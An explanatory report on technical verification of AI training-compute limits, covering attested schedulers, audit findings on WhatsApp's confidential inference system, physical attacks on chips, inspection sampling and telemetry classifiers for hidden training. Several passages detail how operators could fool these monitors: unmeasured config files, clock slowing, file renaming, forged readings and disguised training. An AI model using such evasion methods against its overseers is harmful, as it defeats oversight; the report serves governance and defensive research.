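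Next, the regulator publishes the hash of each approved version in a log that anyone can copy. This stops the company from running a special version for one data centre, or getting one lenient official to approve a version in secret. The log must also be protected from later changes. WhatsApp's log consisted of separately signed entries with no link between them, so Hess and colleagues warned that Meta and Cloudflare could together rewrite its history. They recommended hash-chaining the entries, but the problem was still unresolved when they published their report. Meta replied that an attack would need two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would remove the need to trust any particular outside party.

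The training servers run a second approved image that includes a small program that accepts jobs only from the attested scheduler. When a server starts, it has no key to the cluster's network or to the encrypted training data. It sends its processor and GPU reports to a key server that the company doesn't control, and receives the keys only if the reports pass. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a similar process for commercial customers, in which an outside verifier releases the key to an encrypted model after checking both reports. An administrator who restarts a server with ordinary software can still run programs on it, but that server can't join the cluster or read the protected data.

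Withholding keys stops someone from logging into a server and starting a training job without the scheduler. It doesn't stop a company that keeps an unencrypted copy of the data and connects the same servers with its own network keys. It works best when an outside party, such as a data supplier or the owner of a rented cluster, controls something the company can't replace.

The count of chip-hours used needs separate protection, because it changes constantly and can't be part of a fixed measurement. The scheduler can encrypt the count, but the operator still controls the disk. After a month of training, the operator could shut the scheduler down, restore the disk from a month-old backup and start the approved program again, with the old count and a valid report. To prevent this, the scheduler could send a hash of its latest records to the key server every hour. After a restart, the key server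 would release the keys only for records whose hash matches the last one it received.

### Settings that escape the measurement

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack WhatsApp's system before launch. Six consultants, including Hess and Hussain, spent 12 engineer-weeks on this in February 2025, with access to the source code and working machines. They assumed that the attackers might be Meta's own engineers, so the audit is unusually relevant to the case of an operator that wants to evade its own controls. They found 28 problems and rated eight of them highly severe. Meta fully fixed 16, including six of those eight, and partly fixed another four. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a second review that Meta commissioned, which took 115 person-days.

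One of the most serious problems involved a configuration file that WhatsApp's virtual machines read from a disk the host supplied after the measurement. The file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra file of code. An engineer with access to the host could have used it to load a malicious file with full privileges, and phones would still have received a valid report. Meta now restricts the characters in these variables and checks for dangerous ones, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

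A second gap involved the tables that the hypervisor uses to describe the hardware to a virtual machine. These tables can contain small programs. The auditors wrote one that defined a fake device, which wrote a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory when it started. The tables weren't part of the measurement, so the hash stayed the same. Meta fixed this with a bootloader that verifies the tables.

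A scheduler would have the same weakness if its settings came from such a disk. One unmeasured line could turn off Slurm's enforcement of limits, even if the program itself was approved. Unmeasured clock settings would be another weakness. The files that WhatsApp's virtual machines copied from the host's disk included the configuration of the program that sets the time. This seems harmless for summarising messages, but a scheduler calculates usage by multiplying chips by hours. If the operator made the clock run at half speed, the scheduler would record only half the chip-hours used.

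Even measured files can cause trouble if the hash leaves something out. For WhatsApp's private files, such as prompts and model weights, Meta hashed the contents in the order of the file names but didn't include the names. If the company stored its policy this way, an administrator could rename the files without changing the combined hash:

| Order | Approved file | After renaming | Contents in both cases |
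|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | limits_inference | limits_training | No limit |
| 2 | limits_training | old_limits | 6.9 million chip-hours |

The scheduler would then find no limit on training. Meta didn't fix this problem, partly because its private files can't contain programs that run on the machine. That restriction wouldn't protect a scheduler, because a single number in a data file determines how much training the company can do. Hess and colleagues recommend packing the files into an archive that preserves their names, then hashing the archive.

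Trail of Bits generally recommends measuring all data that a TEE loads, or else treating it as potentially hostile. The company also recommends testing what happens when something is wrong. In one such test, the auditors altered a file so it no longer matched its published hash. The checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. An inspector of the attested scheduler could run similar tests with a bad policy file, an altered clock and an unapproved GPU, confirming each time that the cluster doesn't start.

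### Changes after launch

An attestation report describes the software the machine loaded. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the kernel, they can change the scheduler in memory without changing the measurement. A training cluster may run for months between restarts, which gives an attacker plenty of time.

Part of the remedy is to give attackers less to work with. Gloria Z recommends images that contain little beyond the kernel and the application, with no remote login and no tool for installing software. This is inconvenient for administrators, who normally repair servers by logging in but would instead have to build a new image, get it approved and restart the machine.

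The other part is to limit how long a successful attack stays useful. When the auditors first examined WhatsApp's system, its reports didn't include a fresh random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine and copied its report and connection keys could have used them indefinitely to impersonate the service. Meta now ties each report to a random number from the phone's connection. Hess and colleagues also recommend limiting connection certificates to about an hour. For the scheduler, the key server could issue keys that expire daily and require a restart and a new report before renewing them. A restart would take some time, but the run can resume from its saved weights.

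The approved list also needs updating, because researchers may find a security flaw in a version the regulator has already accepted. Phones running WhatsApp originally accepted old log entries with no expiry date, so an insider could have brought back a version with a published flaw. They also accepted whatever version the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could falsify, so they now check it against AMD's signed certificate. The scheme still fails if someone has extracted the chip's secret key, as researchers have done on some older AMD processors.

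### Approved software with the wrong policy

WhatsApp's system had a switch for turning off the language model, but in one part of the program, the code responded to the switch by sending a message that inference was disabled and then passing the user's request to the model anyway. Hess and colleagues classified this as a code quality issue rather than a security flaw, and recommended adding one line to stop the program after the message. Measured boot would have accurately recorded which program was loaded without detecting the mistake in it. A scheduler with the same mistake would still run a job after logging that it exceeded the compute cap.

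Only reviewing and testing the program can find mistakes like this. Inspectors can submit forbidden jobs, including jobs that split one run across two accounts, and check whether the program blocks them. Publishing the source code lets more people look for errors, though a company may want to restrict access to parts that contain trade secrets.

The policy may also be wrong even when the program works as intended. The attested scheduler still counts chip-hours instead of FLOP and accepts a training job labelled as inference. Attestation proves that nobody changed the program that reads the labels, but the company's staff write the labels.

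A stronger design would have the measured software examine the jobs. It could record hashes of each job's program, data and starting weights, and an inspector could later rerun a sample to check whether the jobs match their descriptions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that security features built into AI chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than other methods. But they list a basic part of verification as an open problem: even with trustworthy system software that can read a chip's memory and programs, nobody can reliably confirm what a disguised workload is doing.

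### A second virtual machine on the same host

A virtual machine can accurately attest to its own software while another one on the same server trains a forbidden model. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in plans to use trusted execution environments (TEEs) for governance. The host's administrator can create a second virtual machine with no monitoring and give it some of the server's GPUs, or all of them at night. The isolation that protects the approved virtual machine also prevents it from detecting the unmonitored one.

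Diverting a small share of the chips is enough. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in which the operator diverts 1% of the computing:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The 10²⁴ FLOP figure is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. At the more realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, the hidden run would take about 290 days.

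One response is to require reports from every GPU as well as from every approved virtual machine. Each GPU has its own certificate, so the regulator can keep a list of the company's chips and look for any that are missing. The operator could still attest a GPU and then move it to another virtual machine. Requesting reports at random times makes this harder, especially if each move means unloading a large model and reloading it. Gloria Z suggests also requiring a GPU to do a quick calculation with the weights it supposedly holds in memory, because the result will arrive late if the weights aren't there.

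Another response is to measure the host as well. A TPM can record the host's firmware, kernel and hypervisor, and the regulator can require a hypervisor that starts only virtual machines on the published list. The operator can then no longer run its own host software, and the regulator must review much more code, which changes more often. A flaw in the hypervisor could still allow unlisted virtual machines to run.

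The problem is much smaller for a cloud provider checking a tenant, because the provider runs the hypervisor and knows which GPUs each virtual machine has. A regulator or foreign state has to get that information from the operator, or account for the chips' computing by other means.

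## Physical tampering and trust in the chip maker

Chip makers designed attestation mainly for cloud customers. A bank that rents a server, for example, wants to hide its data from the cloud company's administrators, who can run any software on the machine but rarely have a reason to physically open it. A dishonest employee might open it anyway, though Gloria Z notes that security cameras and locked cages normally deter this. The designers therefore focused on keeping out hostile software.

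A company under a training cap owns the cages and cameras that guard its chips, and it gains from a false report. It may keep the chips for years, and it can move a server to a private laboratory between inspections. Ansari cites a RAND report that found the H100's security features don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), NVIDIA doesn't claim that its confidential computing resists sophisticated tampering.

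In October 2025, a team with physical access to servers obtained the secret keys that sign attestation reports, SC Media reported. In September 2026, another team forged reports from Intel's TDX after gaining administrator control and brief physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel and AMD told both teams that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks.

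The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the 2025 attack in practice. This gives cloud customers some reassurance but gives regulators little, because when an operator attacks its own servers, there is no victim who might notice the attack.

An extracted key lets its holder sign any report in that chip's name. An operator doesn't need many extracted keys. In the earlier example of an operator that secretly diverts 100 of its 10,000 GPUs, the diverted chips fill only 13 of the 1,250 servers, so the operator can leave the rest untouched.

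A valid report may also come from a different machine than the inspector thinks. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to the encrypted connection that carries it. None of them reliably stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affected Meta's service for WhatsApp. An inspector checking a particular server therefore has to establish which server sent the report, and may have to inspect it in person.

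### Physical defences and their costs

A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion and responds to it. One design surrounds the chip with a conductive mesh and continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. When the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the signing key so the chip can't produce valid reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds an optional step that permanently disables the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

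Manufacturers have protected small encryption processors in this way for decades. In mid-2025, four products held the highest physical-security rating under the US standard FIPS 140, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has extensively tested anti-tamper techniques on the high-performance chips used for AI training.

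Heat is one difficulty. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, work out the effect of enclosing a 700-watt chip in copper 2 cm thick. The temperature difference across the copper is:

ΔT = P × L ÷ (k × A) = 700 × 0.02 ÷ (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43°C

P is the heat in watts, L the thickness in metres, k the conductivity of copper and A the area of the chip in square metres. With the outside held at 20°C, the chip would reach about 63°C, which is tolerable. But newer chips give off up to 1,200 watts, and many need liquid cooling, so pipes have to pass through the enclosure wall without giving an attacker a way in.

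Repairs are a harder problem, because an enclosure that technicians can open is also one that the operator can open. Suppose each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year. An enclosure with eight chips then has a 34% chance of at least one failure, and one with 72 chips has a 98% chance. The operator could install spare chips inside and write off the failed ones, or use one enclosure per chip and pay for many more enclosures. False alarms also cost money if the response destroys the chip. An outsider who learned to set off the alarm remotely could disable an entire data centre, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes keeping the alarm separate from anything an attacker could reach over a network.

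Tamper-evident protection is simpler. Seals and cameras help inspectors detect that someone has opened a server, but don't prevent it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years of work, and aims for deployment within one to three years. Inspectors could fit such seals to chips already in use, but would have to settle disputes about seals broken during honest repairs. The seals would also need to be hard to defeat, since attackers have reportedly defeated some from the Cold War.

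A guarded room protects many servers at once. Baker and colleagues suggest that tamper-evident cameras or server enclosures could protect the chips from outside, and treat protection inside the chips as a useful backup rather than a requirement. Whether these measures restrain the company running the servers depends on who controls them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires shielded racks for the most sensitive models, which cut radio emissions by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels). Such racks help a company keep its secrets from foreign spies but do not restrain the company itself. To restrain the company, an outside party would have to hold a second key to the room or control the cameras, and every repair would need an escort or a recording.

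### How many servers to inspect

Inspectors can't open every server, so they would pick some at random. If a data centre has N servers, of which m have been tampered with, and inspectors examine s of them, the chance of missing every tampered one is roughly:

(1 − s/N)^m

Inspectors would have to examine about 260 of the 1,250 servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 13 that were tampered with. If the operator had tampered with 125 servers, examining 30 would be enough. Both figures assume that inspectors always recognise tampering when they see it. If they recognised it only half the time, they would have to examine twice as many servers.

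When tampering leaves lasting traces, smaller inspections are worthwhile because inspectors can find on a later visit what they missed earlier. Examining 60 servers gives a 47% chance of catching an operator with 13 tampered servers. Five such visits raise the chance to 96%, provided the operator doesn't replace the evidence between visits.

An operator may show inspectors fake hardware instead of the real servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper recommends that inspectors check their hosts' identities, examine the stickers and confirm that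 the equipment runs.

They also propose asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. This is meant to check that the owner still has the chips, but a laboratory could also examine them for tampering. Both methods need trained staff, and Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site visits too expensive for the US export-control agency to use routinely.

### Keys from a chip's own irregularities

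A physically unclonable function (PUF) measures tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip, such as signal delays, and derives a secret from them each time the chip needs it. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) explains that the secret is harder to extract because the chip never stores it permanently. A verifier records the chip's responses when the chip is new and compares later responses with that record.

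The same idea works for an enclosure. If the key depends on the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall, cutting the wall destroys the key, even without a battery. But producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and the key is still present in the chip during use. A PUF also can't stop a tampered chip from computing. It only prevents the owner from signing reports, which matters only if someone requires those reports.

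### Withdrawing trust from old firmware

Software updates can fix some flaws. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one that let a malicious host forge reports from AMD's SEV-SNP, and AMD issued firmware updates (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat machines on the old firmware as insecure as soon as a fix exists.

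This is hard on honest operators, because every affected server in a 10,000-chip cluster has to restart, and the verifier has no acceptable report from a server until it does. A grace period would reduce the disruption but give a cheating operator just as long to use the flaw. Petrie and colleagues propose building the deadline into the hardware, which would stop working unless it received an update regularly, for example every three months.

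The ETH Zurich team had told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, eight months before the public learned of it. Such delays give a vendor time to prepare a fix, but under a treaty, one side's vendor might know for months how to forge reports that the other side still accepts. No simple software patch is possible for the September 2026 attack. Verifiers could refuse reports from every affected processor and lose information about many honestly run machines, or they could keep accepting the reports and rely more on seals and inspections.

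### Who can sign a false report

All these measures protect a genuine chip from its owner, but they don't stop the maker from forging a report. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can in principle sign a report for any software without having the chip. An inspector would see a correct signature and a valid chain of certificates.

A domestic regulator can probably accept having to trust the chip maker. A chip maker that forged reports for a customer would risk its business and prosecution, and the regulator can question its staff. Two rival states have much less reason to accept it. Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap, and both run NVIDIA chips. China can't rule out that Washington has persuaded NVIDIA to certify false keys for American data centres. The United States might trust reports from Chinese data centres, but China might then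 suspect that the chips contain a hidden way to spy on it. If China switches to Huawei's chips, the United States can't be sure that Huawei's keys are genuine.

Scher and Thiergart point out that both sides need to trust everyone who supplied or manufactured a part, including TSMC and the memory maker Micron, as well as the company whose name is on the chip. A back door added at any of these companies could appear in every chip of a production run.

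Baker and colleagues suggest that the states could cancel the maker's authority to approve software and give it to a verifier of their choice. The states would then have to agree on a single verifier, unless they split the authority among several parties. Under a k-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a signing key and the chip accepts new firmware only if at least k of them have signed it. Petrie and colleagues propose this for updates that change the rules on a chip.

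The choice of k involves a trade-off. Any k parties acting together can approve a malicious update, while n − k + 1 parties can block a good one:

| Scheme | Parties needed to approve a malicious update | Parties needed to block a security fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Two rivals would probably insist that both sign every update (2 of 2), so either could leave the other's chips with a known flaw by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues would also let every chip fall back on a permanently approved version with a few basic rules, so that nobody could use compulsory updates to impose increasingly intrusive rules. That version might also keep chips running during a deadlock, but this would be safe only if the version itself had no serious flaws.

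Splitting the firmware key doesn't affect the keys inside the chips. The states could require each chip to have a certificate from each side, issued after their representatives had watched the factory create its key. A maker could then no longer certify a chip that doesn't exist on its own. But the observers would have to be sure that nobody had copied the key during manufacture, and a certificate can't prove that. PUFs would help because each state could record a finished chip's responses itself, without relying on a key the maker had installed. Checking those responses later would show that the chip was the same one, but not that its circuits worked as the maker claimed.

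### Open designs and sampled chips

OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for hardware roots of trust, so anyone can study the circuits and look for a hidden command that signs false reports. According to Gloria Z, some commercial products, including some Chromebook laptops, already use open designs of this kind.

Even with an open root of trust, the AI chip itself remains closed. Scher and Thiergart note that open processors are far less powerful than leading AI hardware, so states couldn't simply train their models on them. States could use a small open processor to monitor a closed chip, but they would then depend on the closed chip to send it accurate information, or on a physical connection that the chip can't bypass.

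A published design also doesn't show what the factory made. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with the design. If the maker put a back door in every chip, scanning one is enough to find it, provided the scan can detect the change. Such a scan is more realistic for a small security processor than for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a secret layout. If the maker altered only a few chips, inspectors must sample enough of them to be likely to find an altered one, as with tampered servers. Some tests destroy the chip, so inspectors can't install the chips they tested and can only infer that the rest of the batch is similar.

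States could reduce their dependence on one factory by buying security processors from three makers and running the same calculation on all three. If one result differed, the system would use the result the other two shared. This protects against one dishonest maker, but not against two that cooperate or a mistake in a design that all three share. A dishonest maker might also use its processor to disrupt the other side's computing.

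Scher and Thiergart think that building a data centre whose hardware both sides trust might take years of joint work. For now, an open design with sampled chips can give a state good reasons to trust one small component, but not a whole AI server.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Researchers disagree about how strong the protection has to be. Petrie and colleagues want chips that resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries". They argue that a single violation might one day have irreversible consequences or make the violator too powerful to punish. Finding a broken seal afterwards would then be of little use, so the hardware itself has to prevent the violation.

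In 2024 they were unsure whether states could break the best enclosures. By 2025, *Technical Options* had concluded that states probably could, though at an unknown cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge.

Ansari argues for the weaker standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA keeps accounts of the material, visits sites, installs cameras and takes environmental samples. Diversion remains physically possible, but a state that cheats is likely to leave evidence. Ansari thinks this can work for chips because even a state would find it uneconomic to attack thousands of them one at a time in a laboratory.

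This argument is weaker for the 13 servers in the earlier example, because an operator that needs to alter only 1% of its machines doesn't need an attack that scales well. The attack published in September 2026 used a device costing less than $200. Tamper evidence could still be enough, but only if inspectors find it before the forbidden run ends.

Suppose inspectors visit every three months and examine 60 servers each time. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100 diverted GPUs takes about 290 days at the realistic rate used earlier. Inspectors would visit three times in that period and have an 85% chance overall of finding at least one tampered server. With 1,000 diverted GPUs, the run takes only 29 days. Inspectors would almost certainly find the tampering at their next visit, since the operator has altered 125 servers, but that visit has about a two-in-three chance of coming after the model is finished.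 Continuous cameras or monthly visits would reveal tampering sooner but cost more.

Ansari's standard therefore suits rules where late discovery still allows an effective response, such as a fine, a product withdrawal or a matching step by another state. Petrie and colleagues have the stronger case if a finished model could do irreversible harm within weeks. But tamper-evident seals could be ready within a few years and fit existing chips, while the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says designers must build tamper protection into a chip before sending the design for manufacture. An agreement made soon would therefore have to begin with seals and inspectors, whichever side is right.

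### Commercial, non-state and state opponents

Ansari sorts opponents into three tiers, each with stronger attacks than the last, but the best defence also depends on whether an inspector can get in.

| Opponent | Likely attack | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reporting | Altered firmware, mislabelled jobs, perhaps simple tampering with a few servers | Signed and current firmware, seals, spot checks, legal penalties |
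| Well-funded group in a country that tolerates it | Selected physical attacks with equipment that anyone can buy | Enclosures that erase keys and disable the chip |
| State | Specialised laboratories, pressure on chip makers, back doors added during manufacture | Jointly held keys, sampled chips, continuous surveillance, random inspection |

Ansari expects companies to rely mostly on software tricks. The recent attacks weaken that assumption, because they needed neither a specialised laboratory nor much money. A company would still have to order staff to tamper with machines and keep them quiet, under a regulator that can search its premises. For this reason, *Technical Options* judges that today's TEEs may be good enough for domestic regulation, but it doesn't extend that judgement to states.

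Chips held by a non-state group in a permissive country may need stronger enclosures than chips held by a state, even if the group has fewer resources. Seals that reveal tampering are useless if no inspector will ever see them, so the chip itself has to resist tampering. The aim is to make breaking each chip cost more than its computing is worth.

A state that has accepted inspections is more capable but also more exposed to detection. It can defeat some enclosures and perhaps corrupt a supplier, but inspectors can return, compare chips and ask why a seal has changed. *Technical Options* also proposes using intelligence agencies to look for evasion and adding sensors whose readings don't depend on the chip's keys. A state that had forged its attestation reports would then also have to produce matching power readings.

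## Detecting hidden training from chip counters and power meters

Training and inference draw power in different patterns, so a verifier may be able to tell them apart without seeing a company's code, data or weights. Power readings can come from the chips' internal sensors, which the operator's software normally controls, or from a meter the verifier owns and attaches to a power cable.

### Why training leaves physical traces

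Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. A backward pass then computes how each weight should change to improve those predictions, and an update applies those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. From this, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) concludes that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator can shift the extra energy use to another time or reduce it by training less, but can't update the weights without it.

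Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, but a verifier can't identify training from this ratio alone, because a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the chip processed. Inference on three million tokens takes about as many operations as training on one million. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and in 101 of them the number of operations per byte fetched from memory was within the range for training. A classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time.

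The power draw of large training runs also rises and falls in a regular cycle. In synchronous training, each chip processes its share of the batch, then the chips exchange results so that they all start the next step with the same weights. They draw a lot of power while computing and less while communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about a second and the drop in power at about 30%.

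Chips training a model together work in step, so their dips in power add up. If the power of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, compared with about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) if the chips fluctuate independently. Power use during inference usually has a much weaker rhythm because requests constantly start and finish at different times.

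### Nine counters read once a second

Software can already monitor NVIDIA's chips through a standard library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of its readings: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Collecting these once a second doesn't noticeably slow a job, and the readings don't include the model's weights or data.

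The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

For each 30-second window, a program calculates 166 statistics, such as average power, how regularly the readings repeat and how fast memory use grows. A random forest of 400 decision trees then estimates the probability that the chip is being used for training. On runs excluded from the data used to build it, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the windows in which the chip was training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

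The classifier also worked on chip models that were missing from its training data. When the researchers left out all data from one model and then tested the classifier on undisguised work from that model, accuracy stayed above 99% for each of the nine models. But a classifier trained on data from only one consumer GPU often did worse than random guessing on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need examples from a range of hardware.

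To test evasion, Rahman and Tajdari played both sides for five rounds, inventing disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. Before it had any examples of disguised training, the classifier missed one type completely. After retraining, it caught every type it had seen. The harder test is a new disguise, so they also left out each of 20 families of evasion in turn and measured how often the classifier caught it:

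| Broad class of evasion | Detection when the classifier had not seen that family |
|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one chip | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 99.6–100% |
| Designing the evasion with knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

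The result for several chips is encouraging, since serious training runs need many of them. Chips that train together have to exchange data, which gives the classifier more evidence. But the tests used at most eight chips in one server, and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be just as distinctive. The tests also used only standard training software, and an evader who wrote low-level code for the chip might be harder to detect.

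The researchers describe the last row of the table as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. Between states this might be the normal situation, because a state will probably want to inspect a rival's monitoring software before letting it into its data centres. If the operator agreed to hand over the raw readings, the verifier could instead run a secret classifier on its own computers. It would also have to keep changing the classifier, because evaders who knew the previous version escaped detection up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained it.

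### False alarms among 10,000 chips

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is low for a single chip. In a data centre where 10,000 chips all run inference, the expected number of flags in each 30-second window is:

10,000 × 0.0306 = 306

A day has 2,880 such windows, so the regulator would receive about 880,000 false flags a day. If the operator secretly trained on 100 of the chips, the classifier would flag about 99 of them in each window, along with 303 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in four would be correct.

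The regulator can reduce false alarms by counting each chip's flags over an hour. This works better than flagging only the windows that the classifier rates as very likely to be training, which would miss more real training. In the 120 windows of an hour, a chip running inference would average 3.7 flags, a chip training openly would average 119, and an evader caught in only 43% of windows would average 52. If the errors were independent, the regulator could investigate only chips with at least 20 flags in an hour and expect less than one false alarm a year from the whole data centre.

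But the errors probably aren't independent. An inference program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. In the worst case, the same 306 chips would raise false alarms all day, and waiting longer wouldn't help. The regulator would have to find out what those chips were doing, perhaps by rerunning a sample of their work, and then add the results to the classifier's examples.

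It can also look for chips that change together. If the operator started training on 1,000 chips, the number of flags in each window would jump from 306 to about 1,260. An honest operator might cause a similar jump by moving many chips to a new inference program, so the jump would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

The 3.06% rate may not hold in a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test, for example, inference services with many simultaneous users or large data-processing jobs. A regulator would need to measure the rate on each site's ordinary work, at a time when it had other evidence that no training was taking place.

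### Readings that the operator can forge

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider checking a tenant can usually rely on this, so the method could help providers soon. But when a regulator checks an operator, the operator's software reads the counters, and it could invent the numbers or replay a recording of the same chip doing permitted work. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the readings it received would match those from real inference.

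For this case, Rahman and Tajdari require three hardware protections:

1. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter, such as a protected area in the chip's firmware. Otherwise, someone with administrator rights can return false values.
2. The hardware must sign the readings and include a fresh random number, as in attestation, so that the operator can't substitute readings from another chip or an earlier day.
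3. The monitoring program must start securely and attest to its own software, including the classifier. Otherwise, the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

These protections aren't available today as a complete system. The second and third also depend on signing keys inside the hardware, which an operator with physical access may be able to extract.

An outside meter gives a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 programs on a desktop computer and compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. For ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded on average to 0.97 extra watts at the wall, though individual estimates were typically off by tens of watts. Some of the disguises also made the computer's main processor work hard, which showed up at the plug but not in the GPU's counters. The rest of the machine then drew 180–230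 watts instead of the usual 68–80.

### Timed tasks for untrusted machines

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers a verifier that trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU, and so ignores the GPU's own readings. The verifier sends the GPU a task with a random element, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and measures how long a correct answer takes. A GPU that is busy with other work will answer late.

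The researchers designed four types of task. One is a search by trial and error, which thousands of small processing units on the GPU can share. Another is a chain of calculations that must happen in order, so extra units don't speed it up. A third multiplies large matrices on the same circuits that AI models use.

The remaining task tests the chip's memory. The verifier first fills part of it with random data, which the operator can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number, and the chip must combine this number with data from many scattered places in that memory. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower link. The extra delay is roughly:

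delay ≈ S ÷ B

Fetching data would add a delay of about S/B, where S is the amount of data and B is the speed of the link. Fetching 32 GB over a link that carries 64 GB a second would add about half a second, which a verifier could detect even over a network.

Monfared and colleagues ran the search task on an NVIDIA T4, a small GPU, while it was also running a language model. A model that took up about 2 GB of memory slowed the answers moderately, and one that took up about 9 GB slowed them more. The timing therefore gives some indication of how busy a chip is, but it doesn't show whether the chip is training. The competing work in this experiment was all inference. The researchers describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

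The approach works better on chips that are supposed to be idle. For example, a company might agree to leave 2,000 chips unused during a pause on training. A verifier could fill most of their memory with random data and check it at random times, leaving little room for a large model. On chips that serve customers, the tasks would compete with paid work. Continuous tasks use a lot of power. Occasional memory checks use less, but the random data still takes up memory.

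The verifier must also know which chip sent the answer. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic to identify its model. These differences don't distinguish two chips of the same model, so an undeclared H100 could send the answer in place of a declared one.

### A probe on one chip's power cables

A verifier with its own sensor doesn't need the chip to report anything. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current's magnetic field 10 million times a second. An operator can change these readings only by changing what the chip does or interfering with the probe.

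The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and other activity with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The most recognisable part of training was the update at the end of each step. Memory speed limits this update, so the rest of the chip is less busy and the power dips briefly.

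Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each method after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the methods, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which mixed small updates with inference. Adding a rule that searched for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule for that method, and an evader who knew about it would probably try a different one.

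They also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A verifier couldn't rely on this with a real run, so it would need longer recordings or several from the same chip. The results also come from a single chip, whereas the NVML study covered nine chip models.

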